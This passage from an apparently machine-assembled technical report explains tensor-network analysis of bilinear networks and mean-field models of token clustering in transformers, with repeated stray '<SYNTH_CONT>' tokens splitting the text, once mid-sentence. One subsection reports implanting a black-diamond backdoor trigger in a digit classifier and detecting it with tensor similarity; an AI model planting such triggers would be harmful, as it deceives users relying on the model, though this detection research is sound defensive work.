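The threshold-circuit bounds hold for any weights, so they don't show how a particular network works. Tensor-network methods analyze a network through its weights. If the network only adds and multiplies, with no softmax or ReLU, its output is a polynomial in its input, and the weights determine every coefficient. Researchers can then study the network without running it on any data.

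### Tensors and contraction

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index, a matrix has two, and a third-order tensor has three, like a stack of matrices. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes contraction as summing over paired indices of two tensors and leaving the other indices free. Matrix multiplication is the most familiar example of contraction.

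Let T be a stack of two matrices. T₁ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and T₂ has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Contracting the last index of T with x = (3, 2) multiplies each matrix by x, which gives T₁x = (2, 0) and T₂x = (1, 1). Contracting with x again takes the dot product of each result with x, which gives 6 and 5, so the eight numbers in T map (3, 2) to (6, 5).

A tensor network stores a large tensor as several small ones and a plan for contracting them. In machine learning, the term can also mean a neural network in which small tensors replace each weight matrix, mainly to save memory. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (Hamreras, Singh and Orus, 2025) discusses these networks. They keep their ReLUs, so they are not polynomials and the methods below don't apply to them.

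### A bilinear layer as a tensor

Many current language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two linear maps of the input coordinate by coordinate after passing one of them through a curved function. A bilinear layer omits the curved function:

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Multiplying out the brackets gives

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Tₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Tₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₖₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

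so the layer is a third-order tensor with one matrix per output. The tensor in the example is a layer with two neurons. L has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), R has rows (0, 1) and (1, −1), and D is the identity. The first neuron computes x₁x₂, which is 6 for the input (3, 2), and the second computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which is 5.

T₂ contains both −x₁x₂ and +x₂x₁, which cancel and leave x₁² − x₂². Because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of their coefficients affects the output. We can therefore replace each matrix with the average of itself and its transpose. T₁ becomes S₁, with rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), and T₂ becomes S₂, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Two layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices are equal, even if their L and R differ.

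### Eigenvectors as candidate features

To explain the output along a direction u, we add up the symmetric matrices with weights from u, which gives a single matrix Q = Σₖ uₖSₖ. Because Q is symmetric, it has real eigenvalues λ and perpendicular eigenvectors v of length 1, and

u · y = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no products between them, so each is a candidate feature. For the first output of the example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2:

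x₁x₂ = ½((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

If x₁ and x₂ are bits, this is their AND. The two terms are 1/4 and −1/4 when one bit is on, so they cancel, and 1 and 0 when both are on, so they sum to 1. An AND of two inputs therefore appears in the weights as two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign.

The second output has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), at 45° to those of the first. Eigenvectors are perpendicular only within one output's decomposition, so a layer with many outputs can have more candidate features than dimensions.

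The account predicts that each feature a layer computes is a low-rank quadratic form of the layer's input, meaning only a few of its eigenvalues are far from zero. The formula is exact for any input, so it does not require features to be sparse, whereas the constructions for Boolean circuits in superposition do. Every symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, including one built from random weights, so finding them does not test the account.

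Because the eigenvectors must be perpendicular, they can also differ from the real features. Suppose an output adds the squares of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Q then has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36), and its eigenvectors are (3, 1)/√10 and (1, −3)/√10, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues together reproduce the output exactly, but neither eigenvector is one of the two feature directions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, expect this restriction to limit the method when many eigenvalues are large.

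### Eigenvectors of trained networks

Pearce and colleagues first trained small classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each digit, they took u to be the direction that raises that digit's score. Few of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero, and a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved accuracy to within about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each in a different position. The leading eigenvectors of two networks trained from different random starts had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting that was visible in the weights.

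In one test with a known answer, the network had to detect whether an image resembled either a target image or its negative. The weights yielded one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target. One eigenvector is enough for both cases because squaring removes the sign.

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvectors causally affect the model's predictions. They used only the weights to compute image masks that should activate one eigenvector without changing the activations of the other leading ones. Adding a mask for the digit 3 to test images lowered accuracy significantly more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, and the errors shifted towards 3.

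Nobody knows in advance which output directions are meaningful in the middle layers of a language model, so Pearce and colleagues used SAE latents. Their main example, which they acknowledge cherry-picking, comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. One latent becomes active at negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its strongest interactions pair a negation feature with features that favor negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. The two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, close to the pattern of an AND. An approximation using only their two eigenvectors correlates at 0.66 with the latent's activation.

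They then looked at many latents in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters. On inputs where a latent was active, one eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most latents two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The result also depends on the SAE. When they trained an SAE 16 times longer, the mean correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low rank therefore depends on both the layer and the chosen output directions. The evidence for the language models comes from these correlations, not from interventions.

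### Polynomial attention and the letter-counting task

Attention can also be a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replace softmax with the product of two scores:

sᵢⱼ = (Q₁xᵢ · K₁xⱼ)(Q₂xᵢ · K₂xⱼ)

The head then writes Σⱼ sᵢⱼ OVxⱼ. Each term has two factors of xᵢ and three of xⱼ, so the head's output is a polynomial of degree 5. The attention weights sᵢⱼ can be negative and need not add up to 1.

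Such a head can count letters. If every position has an extra coordinate fixed at 1, and the queries and keys read only that coordinate, all scores are 1. The head then adds up the letters instead of averaging them. For "a a b a b" it gives (3, 2), a difference of 1. In general the difference is A − B, so a lead of one letter gives a margin of 1 at any length. This difference is a polynomial of degree 1 in the letter coordinates.

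No polynomial in A − B can give the "yes" or "no" answer for inputs of every length. It would have to be 0 for every negative difference, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is 0 everywhere. At a fixed length, a polynomial can give the answer, but its degree grows with the length. With five letters, the difference is −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. A polynomial that is 0 at the first three values and 1 at the last three must have zero slope at least twice on each side, so its degree is at least 5. For an odd number n of letters, the same argument gives a degree of at least n. Each bilinear layer at most doubles the degree, so an exact answer for 1,001 letters takes at least ten layers after the count. A tensor network can therefore describe how a model computes a score, but it usually leaves out the final comparison.

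### Deep stacks

A stack of L bilinear layers is a polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. With three layers, 256 input coordinates and a constant, the full tensor has 257⁸ entries per output, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid writing it out. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Working upwards from the input, make each layer's tensor orthonormal and move the remainder into the next layer, so that the network's function stays the same.
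2. Working downwards from the output, calculate how much each hidden direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network.
3. Remove the directions that contribute least.

They applied this to a three-layer network, without attention, that reads house numbers in photographs from the SVHN dataset. They could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy. At the four points where layers meet, standard singular value decomposition, applied to each layer separately, gave an effective number of dimensions between 83 and 229. Analyzing the whole network gave between 2 and 13. Most of what a layer seems able to pass on therefore has little effect on the network's tensor.

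In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the interactions' total size. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so these layers mostly add up patterns, and most of the multiplying between inputs happens in the third layer. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the third layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits.

The method's memory use grows with the cube of the network's width, so a width of 4,096 requires storing about 69 billion numbers. Dooms and colleagues also expect interactions across many layers to be harder to interpret.

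### Tensor similarity

Comparing two networks weight by weight is unreliable because different weights can compute the same function. Swapping L and R, or doubling L and halving R, changes nothing in the output. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore compare the symmetrized tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The similarity is the ordinary cosine applied to tensors, and it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. In the two-neuron example, x₁x₂ has a similarity of 0 with x₁² − x₂² and 0.71 with (x₁ + x₂)²/4.

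The plain cosine has no direct meaning in terms of outputs, so they also define a Gaussian version. It equals the average product of the two networks' outputs, suitably scaled, over random inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. For quadratic functions with symmetric matrices A and B, the average is

2 Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ + tr(A) tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This changes the similarity of x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)²/4 from 0.71 to 0.58. The guarantee still holds, and nobody has to draw any samples.

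For deeper networks, a matrix G carries the comparison from one layer to the next. It starts as the identity, and each bilinear layer updates it to

D_A [(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)] D_Bᵀ

The second product accounts for the symmetry between L and R. The trace of the last G equals ⟨A, B⟩ up to a factor that cancels in the cosine.

This shortcut symmetrizes each layer separately, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another does the same with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but they share no first-layer products, so G and the similarity are both 0. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low score may only reflect different intermediate steps, as it does here.

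### Forgetting, grokking and a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on planned changes to the training data. They trained a one-layer bilinear network on the SVHN digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s and later put them back. The part of the tensor that produces the score for 9 was similar across all stages without 9s and nearly orthogonal to the same part in the stages with them. Output similarity and plain weight similarity showed the change much less clearly.

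The second test concerned grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to solve new ones. A bilinear layer learned to add numbers modulo 113. Comparing every pair of checkpoints revealed three groups: the random start, memorization and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after accuracy on new examples reached 100%, and the frequencies the network uses for addition settled only near the end of training.

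For the third test, they implanted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labeling those images as 9. The attack then worked 96% of the time, although accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They scored each measure by how much more similar checkpoints were within the periods before and after the attack than across them:

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
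| outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| cosine of the raw weights | 0.15 |
| tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure is the best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without that knowledge, but only by comparing checkpoints from before and after the attack.

The fourth test used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity distinguished several periods of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Unlike in the other tests, nobody knew which changes the measure should find. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting changes than at locating the components that cause them.

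Averaging over Gaussian inputs can also give a low score to two networks that agree on all real text. Language models never receive Gaussian inputs in the residual stream, so the differences that lower the score don't matter in practice.

### The cost of a polynomial architecture

The main objection is that this analysis requires a different architecture. If polynomial models performed much worse, developers would have little reason to use them, and exact results about them might be of little help in understanding the models people use.

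The reported drops in performance are modest. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models of about 500 million parameters and measured how much data each needed to reach the same loss. The table compares his result with those of the earlier papers.

| Source | Change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | bilinear MLPs in a small language model | about 6% more data, but no more training time |
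| Pearce and colleagues | TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) converted by fine-tuning | loss higher by about 0.05 |
| Riggs | bilinear MLPs and attention | about 4% more data |
| Dooms and colleagues | bilinear instead of ReLU image classifiers | 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points of accuracy |

Dooms and colleagues nevertheless describe the accuracy as equal in their abstract. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention performs between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. His smaller models did much worse than their standard counterparts, possibly because he started from settings tuned for softmax at that size. His larger models normalized their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so they were not entirely tensor networks. All of these experiments used models much smaller than frontier models.

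Bilinear attention is also less expressive than softmax attention. With heads of dimension d, its score matrix has rank at most d² (16,384 for d = 128), whereas softmax has no such limit.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to get the performance of a gated MLP while keeping readable eigenvectors. They put a mild curve back into one side of the product:

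σ(z) = (z − 0.01 sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|)

where sgn(z) is the sign of z. On MNIST, the test loss fell from 0.143 for a bilinear network to 0.083, with almost the same accuracy. On simple stories, the loss was 1.902 instead of 1.907. The most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to those of bilinear networks. But the layer is no longer a quadratic form, since σ turns 2 into about 1 and 10 into about 1.7. The eigenvectors then describe an approximation, and similarity to a bilinear network's eigenvectors doesn't show that the new network uses them in the same way.

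### Ordinary transformers as input-dependent tensors

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, leave the architecture alone and give up the independence from data. They run an ordinary transformer on one input and freeze everything that makes it nonlinear: the attention weights, the standard deviations in layer normalization, and the ratio φ(z)/z by which each activation function φ scales its input. What remains is linear. Apart from bias terms, the output at position i is

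F(X)ᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼxⱼ

where each Tᵢⱼ is a matrix. Together these matrices form a fourth-order tensor, which records how every coordinate at every input position contributes to every coordinate of the output.

The tensor is exact for that input only. Suppose a layer squares its input. The ratio frozen at z = 3 is 3, which predicts 9.3 at z = 3.1, but the true value is 9.61. The tangent line at 3 predicts 9.6, so the frozen tensor isn't the best linear approximation near that input. For any function and any nonzero input, some linear map gives the right output, so the existence of such a tensor rules nothing out. Only its predictions for other inputs can test it.

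Atad and colleagues made such predictions with Pythia-1B. They averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as profession to workplace, and applied the average to new subjects. On most relations, this matched the model's answers more often than an earlier linear method did. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods performed close to chance.

They also used the tensor to rank input tokens by importance, then masked the top-ranked tokens and measured how much the final activations changed. In BERT, a model that reads whole texts, their better ranking scored 0.158, while every ranking based on attention weights scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that generate text. With 128 tokens and a width of 2,048, the tensor has about 69 billion entries, and their experiments stopped at models of about a billion parameters.

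Working from the weights of an ordinary MLP is harder still. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a language model's weights into subcomponents. It then uses the neurons that two subcomponents share, and how often both are active, to estimate how strongly they interact. This measure needs activation data, and the paper describes it as crude. By contrast, the tensor of a bilinear layer gives every interaction exactly.

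### Results that would count against the account

High-rank interaction matrices would be the most direct evidence against the account. Researchers would have to choose the output directions beforehand, because Pearce and colleagues' results varied so much with SAE training. They could then compare the eigenvalues with those of a random symmetric matrix of the same size and scale. If reproducing a feature took hundreds of eigenvectors, the decomposition would be correct but would explain little.

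Eigenvectors may also have no causal role. Researchers can test this precisely in a bilinear layer by subtracting a single term λ(v · x)² from the output along u and leaving everything else unchanged. If the network uses v as a feature, the model's behavior should change in a way that is predictable from the meaning of v. If the behavior stays the same for most leading eigenvectors, they are not features in the sense of this report, even if they look interpretable. Researchers could also test this with an interchange intervention on v · x.

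Finally, the mechanisms might exist only in polynomial models. Reversing the sign of v · x in a standard MLP would test this. If the quadratic form holds there, the output along u should stay the same, because it depends only on the square of v · x. Algebra guarantees this in a bilinear layer without biases, but not in a layer with ReLU or a gate. Polynomial methods can be useful for standard models even if the test fails. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies them to ordinary activations, but this describes the activations and not the layers that produce them.

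The converted TinyLlama would allow a closer comparison because it begins as a standard model and becomes bilinear during fine-tuning. Researchers could find a circuit in the converted weights and test the same interventions in the original. Pearce and colleagues compared the models' losses but not their mechanisms. If circuits from converted models regularly failed in the originals, the exact analysis would apply only to bilinear models, which few people use.

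## Continuous dynamics across layers

Unlike tensor methods, continuous models are not exact. They leave out most of the detail in each layer of an ordinary transformer and describe how the token vectors change across layers.

### Layers as time steps

Let Xₖ contain the residual-stream vectors of all tokens after k layers. Each layer adds an update:

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ + h Fₖ(Xₖ)

Here F is a velocity and h is the length of a time step. If we take more and shorter steps over the same total time, the sequence approaches the solution of a differential equation:

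dX/dt = Fₜ(X)

In the other direction, a transformer looks like Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such an equation numerically, with one step per layer.

The approximation is good only if the velocity changes little within a step. Suppose F(x) = −x and x starts at 1. One step of length 1 takes x to 0, two steps of length 1/2 take it to 1/4, and the exact solution after the same time is 1/e, or about 0.37. If a layer erases a number in one step, the continuous equation with the same F describes it badly.

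### Tokens on a sphere

In 2023, Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proposed a model in which tokens are particles that attract each other. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, reviews what mathematicians have proved about it. Layer normalization gives all vectors about the same length, so the model places every token on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Token i moves with velocity

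dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ), where αᵢⱼ = exp(β xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β xᵢ · xₘ)

P removes the part of the sum that points along xᵢ, which keeps the token on the sphere. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly attention favors similar tokens. The model has one head, no MLP and no causal mask, and Q, K and V are the identity matrix in every layer. Each token therefore moves towards a weighted average of all tokens.

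For the string "a a b a b", put the three a's at a point u_a and the two b's at u_b, 90° away, and let β = 1. An a has a dot product of 1 with each a, including itself, and 0 with each b. Its weighted average is

(3e u_a + 2 u_b) / (3e + 2)

P removes the part along u_a, so the a's move towards the b's at speed 2/(3e + 2), about 0.20. By the same calculation, the b's move towards the a's at speed 3/(2e + 3), about 0.36. The minority b's move faster because 36% of each b's attention weight is on the a's, while only 20% of each a's is on the b's.

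The two groups' speeds change as the angle between them closes, and they meet about 34.5° from where the a's started and 55.5° from where the b's started. With equal numbers of a's and b's, they would meet at 45°, so the final position still shows which letter had the majority. But all five vectors are now the same, so they no longer show which letter was at which position. The hand-built counting head avoids this loss by writing its averages into empty coordinates.

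### Collapse and how long it takes

The main theorem is that tokens almost always converge to a single point. It holds for any β ≥ 0, two or more tokens, and three or more dimensions. The exceptions are balanced arrangements, which almost any small disturbance would break. For example, when two tokens are at opposite points on the sphere, each token's average lies along that token's own axis, so P removes the average and neither token moves.

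If all tokens start in the same half of the sphere, they approach the meeting point exponentially fast. Random tokens almost surely satisfy this condition when there are no more tokens than dimensions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that covers prompts of up to 4,096 tokens.

Exponential convergence can still be very slow. With β = 10 instead of 1, the a's in the example start at 2/(3e¹⁰ + 2), or about 0.00003, because each group attends almost entirely to itself. Convergence is therefore initially 6,500 times slower. Rigollet describes how well-separated groups of tokens each contract within a time of order β and then stay apart for a time that grows exponentially with β. Such long-lived arrangements are called metastable. When β is very large, the closest pair of clusters merges first while the others barely move.

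Metastability makes the theorem hard to test. If a researcher finds several clusters in the last layer, the tokens may just need more layers to merge. Researchers can derive a definite prediction from the theory only after fixing β and the amount of time that one layer represents.

Exact rates are available in the equiangular model, where every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ. By symmetry all pairs stay equal, and a single equation describes n tokens:

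dρ/dt = 2e^(βρ) (1 − ρ)((n − 1)ρ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βρ))

For five mutually orthogonal tokens with β = 1, ρ initially rises at a rate of 2/(e + 4), or about 0.30. As ρ approaches 1, 1 − ρ shrinks like e^(−2t). This assumes normalization after the attention update. If normalization comes before attention, as in most current models, 1 − ρ shrinks only like 1/t², because the vectors keep getting longer and an update of a given size turns a longer vector less.

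The same model has a phase transition for long contexts when β = γ log n, which makes attention sharper as the number of tokens n grows. A token's attention weight on itself is then proportional to n^γ, and its weights on all other tokens sum to about n^(1 + γρ). The weight on itself is larger when γ exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), which is 2 for ρ = 0.5. With that ρ and 10,000 tokens, a token's share of its own attention is about 1% at γ = 1, 50% at γ = 2 and 99% at γ = 3. For the same ρ, in the limit of long contexts, the attention outputs of any two tokens have a cosine of 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at it and 0.5 above it. The tokens themselves stay more distinct, because the residual connection adds these outputs to the existing stream. Some long-context models, including Qwen, scale attention with log n.

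### Other weight matrices

The theory's predictions change when Q, K and V are not the identity, as in real transformers. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2025), in *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime*, allowed any invertible matrices, the same in every layer, and studied many tokens with large β. At first the tokens hardly affect each other, and each moves towards the subspace belonging to the eigenvalue of VKᵀQ with the largest real part. Later, over times of order β, the tokens either form clusters within that subspace or spread out, depending on the weights. If V is a rotation and QᵀK is the identity, tokens can circle forever.

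Alcalde, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime*, calculated how closely the tokens approach the subspace when VKᵀQ is symmetric. Up to constant factors, the remaining distance is at most

√(log(β + 1)/β) e^(Ct) + e^(−ct)

The second term shrinks as the tokens gather, but the first grows, so the bound is useful only up to a time of order log β. In a simulation with 2,000 tokens in three dimensions, the tokens first gathered around a circle, as the theorem predicts, and later moved away from it toward the direction that V stretches most.

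So the theory can identify directions, but they are the same for every token, regardless of the token's meaning. The geometric prediction is about distances between tokens and does not restrict the angle between the directions for two concepts, such as gender and number.

*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes self-attention without normalization, using the matrices W = QᵀK/√dₖ and A = WV⁻¹. It shows that if A is symmetric, distances between tokens never shrink when all its eigenvalues are positive and never grow when all are negative. Distance here means the length that A defines. The one-dimensional case with W positive shows why. A larger token attends more to other large tokens, so its weighted average is larger. A positive V raises it relative to smaller tokens, which widens the gap, and a negative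 V lowers it relative to them, which narrows the gap.

This is consistent with the collapse theorem, even though A is positive when all matrices are the identity, because the two results concern different quantities. For two free tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the difference initially grows at a rate of (e − 1)/(e + 1) ≈ 0.46, while the sum grows at a rate of 1. The tokens therefore move apart while the angle between them shrinks. Normalization removes the lengths and leaves the angle. Anyone who tests for clustering therefore has to specify whether they mean distances or angles, and whether they measure before or after normalization.

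### Clustering in trained networks

The clearest example of gradual clustering comes from ALBERT, a language model that reuses the same weights in every layer. Rigollet shows that the cosine similarities between its tokens concentrate increasingly near 1 across layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. Most models have different weights in each layer, so they fit the theory less well.

Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, found that in GPT-2 Medium trained on WikiText-103, the most common cosine similarity between two tokens is 1.0 in every layer. The theory predicts that tokens come together as they pass through the network. The high similarity is consistent with this, but it doesn't show the tokens coming together because it is already present in early layers.

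Masumura and Taki call their finding partial rank collapse. In full rank collapse, all tokens have the same vector, so the matrix of token vectors has rank 1. According to an earlier theorem, this happens extremely fast in a network with only attention and no residual connections, because each layer reduces the tokens' distance from a common vector to at most a constant times the cube of that distance. If the constant is 1, a distance of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then 0.000000007. In trained image classifiers without residual connections around attention, accuracy on ten kinds of image fell from 64% with two layers to 49% with eight and 10% (chance) with twelve. Residual connections and MLPs counteract the collapse, so the theorem does not apply to ordinary transformers.

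Pham and colleagues tested their sign condition by training 24-layer models with matrices constrained to satisfy it. After training, they removed layer normalization and the MLPs and measured the average distance between tokens at each layer. The distance fell in the model built to contract and rose in the one built to expand. It also rose in GPT-2 with the same parts removed. These tests confirm that the theorem describes attention on its own. They are weaker evidence about the complete networks, since a model without its MLPs no longer performs the task it was trained for. With all parts in place, the expanding model had a test perplexity of 32.07, compared with 33.05 for the contracting one and 32.37 for an unconstrained one (lower is better), so contraction seems to harm performance somewhat.

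Llama models behave differently. Many language models have an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives a large share of attention despite having little meaning. *OrthoRank* (Shin, Oh and Oh, 2025) measured cosine similarities between normalized token vectors in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The other tokens' similarity to the first token dropped sharply right after the layer where the sink appears (layer 4 in Llama, layer 2 in Mistral), then tended to rise with depth. The first token hardly changed direction. Similarity among the other tokens showed no consistent trend.

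The particle model can account for part of this if we add a causal mask. The first token then attends only to itself, so its attention average is its own position. P removes that average, and the token stays still while it attracts the others. However, Shin and colleagues suggest that the first token stays still because a few of its coordinates are very large and the residual connection carries them from layer to layer. The particle model also predicts that the other tokens eventually approach each other, but tokens can be modestly similar to the first token without being close to each other. For example, two tokens can each have a cosine of 0.3 with the first token and only 0.09 with each other. The Llama result counts against steady clustering of all tokens at these depths, but not against the theorem, whose assumptions about the weights don't hold in Llama.

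### Leaving the cluster near the output

Complete collapse would make a language model useless, because it has to predict a different next token at each position. The theorems allow collapse because they treat the weights as given. In *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026) asked what happens when some of the weights are trained. In their model, fixed attention pulls tokens together, random noise disturbs them slightly, and training adjusts only each layer's MLP, with a penalty on large weights.

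Training then produces three phases. Tokens cluster in the early layers, stay clustered through the middle, and can leave the cluster near the output. This happens because attention undoes early changes. Suppose attention pulls a displaced token back at a rate proportional to its displacement, with a rate constant of 1. An MLP's push five time units before the end then loses 99.3% of its effect by the output (e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007). Early pushes are still penalized, so training concentrates most of the pushing in the last layers.

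Isobe and colleagues proved that a single step of gradient descent can already produce the escape. For fully optimized weights, they proved that the energy gap between the tokens and a clustered state is at most

C(e^(−at) + e^(−a(T − t)))

where T is the total depth. This is large only near the input and the output. The proof requires a symmetric attention matrix with positive eigenvalues and a single largest one, an MLP that is linear in its trainable weights, tokens that already lean towards one cluster, and a loss that varies little compared with the weight penalty. The bound permits an escape at the output but doesn't guarantee one. In simulations with 64 tokens on a circle, all three phases appeared in each of 20 runs at the standard settings, and making the network deeper lengthened the middle phase without widening the final one. There are no tests yet in a pretrained transformer.

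Weights that change with depth might also prevent clusters from forming. In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) trained language models whose weights are smooth functions of depth, and found that the eigenvalues of the attention matrices grew towards the output. They also simulated 40 points in three dimensions under attention alone. The points formed clusters when the weights were the same at all depths, but not when the weights grew with depth.

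### Fitting the path of the residual stream

Other researchers begin with measured activations and look for regularities in how they change. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of short texts through Llama 3.1 8B, recording its vector before each attention layer and each MLP. The vector changed faster in later layers, with the steepest increase in speed in the last third. When they plotted each coordinate against its rate of change, the curve made 10.7 rotations on average, compared with about zero after they shuffled the layer order.

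The rotations are weak evidence of a special mechanism. Any smooth quantity that repeatedly rises and falls traces loops when its rate of change is plotted against its value, because the point moves right while the rate is positive and left while the rate is negative. Shuffling the layers destroys this smoothness along with any other structure in their order, so a smooth random sequence or a network with random weights would be a better control.

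In a more informative experiment, they moved the activation to various points in a plane and let the remaining layers run. After changes in middle layers, the activation tended to return towards its usual path, but after changes at the first and second-to-last layers, it often ended up far away. The return towards the usual path resembles the effect of an attractor, a state to which a system returns after a disturbance, and fits with the activation plateaus described earlier. But the experiment used one prompt, and the plane covers only two of the 4,096 dimensions.

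A linear map can also predict much of the movement. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fitted a single matrix to all the layer-to-layer changes in Qwen2.5-3B, separately for questions on each of five subjects. The average error was 19.0% of the next vector's length, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change, so most of the apparent accuracy comes from the residual connection. The fit was very good in the middle layers, poorer at the last layer, and explained none of the variance at the first. A low error in the middle layers also doesn't show that the remaining nonlinear part is unimportant, because a small component can determine the next token.

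### What a flexible flow can fit

Describing a transformer's layers as a continuous flow rules out very little unless someone fixes the equation beforehand. For any finite set of measured paths, we can join the points at successive layers with straight lines and use each line's slope as the velocity during that layer. The resulting time-dependent flow reproduces every measurement exactly. This construction fails only if two paths meet at the same point at the same time, and in thousands of dimensions a small detour avoids this. A flow with well-behaved velocities can't merge two different states in a finite time, but Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random real-valued weights almost never do so either.

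Neural-ODE transformers show that a network can work well as a smooth flow. On OpenWebText, Tong and colleagues' largest model reached a perplexity of 9.68, compared with 10.17 for a standard Llama model of about a billion parameters. On WikiText-103, their small model matched GPT (22.84 against 22.87), while sharing one set of weights across layers gave 36.27, which is evidence against treating shared weights as a harmless simplification. These results don't show that ordinary transformers are smooth flows, because the neural-ODE architecture forces the weights to change smoothly. In ordinary transformers, Tong and colleagues found no clear pattern in how the eigenvalues change from layer to layer.

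### Tests of the continuous picture

The small-step assumption can be tested directly by replacing each layer of a trained transformer with two copies of itself, each adding half of the original update. If the network approximates its differential equation well, its output should hardly change. For a single layer, the difference is roughly

¼ F′(x)F(x)

where F′ is the matrix of derivatives of F. The difference is small if the layer's update barely depends on what the layer itself has just written. A layer that erases a number by adding −x fails, because two half steps leave a quarter of it.

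The letter-counting head passes the test exactly, although it makes one large jump. Its first half step writes (3/10, 2/10) into the empty coordinates. The second half step reads only the letter coordinates, which haven't changed, so it adds the same amount again. Passing the test therefore wouldn't show that a network computes gradually, though failing it would refute the small-step assumption. Tong and colleagues changed the number of steps in their models from 18 to 9, 12 or 24, but fine-tuned the models afterwards, which could have repaired any damage.

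The most direct test of a clustering theorem is to find layers that meet its conditions and check whether tokens in the complete network move as it predicts. Researchers would have to choose the layers from the weights alone, before looking at any activations. If A has only negative eigenvalues and distances between tokens still grow, then normalization, the MLPs or the other heads matter too much for the theorem to describe the model.

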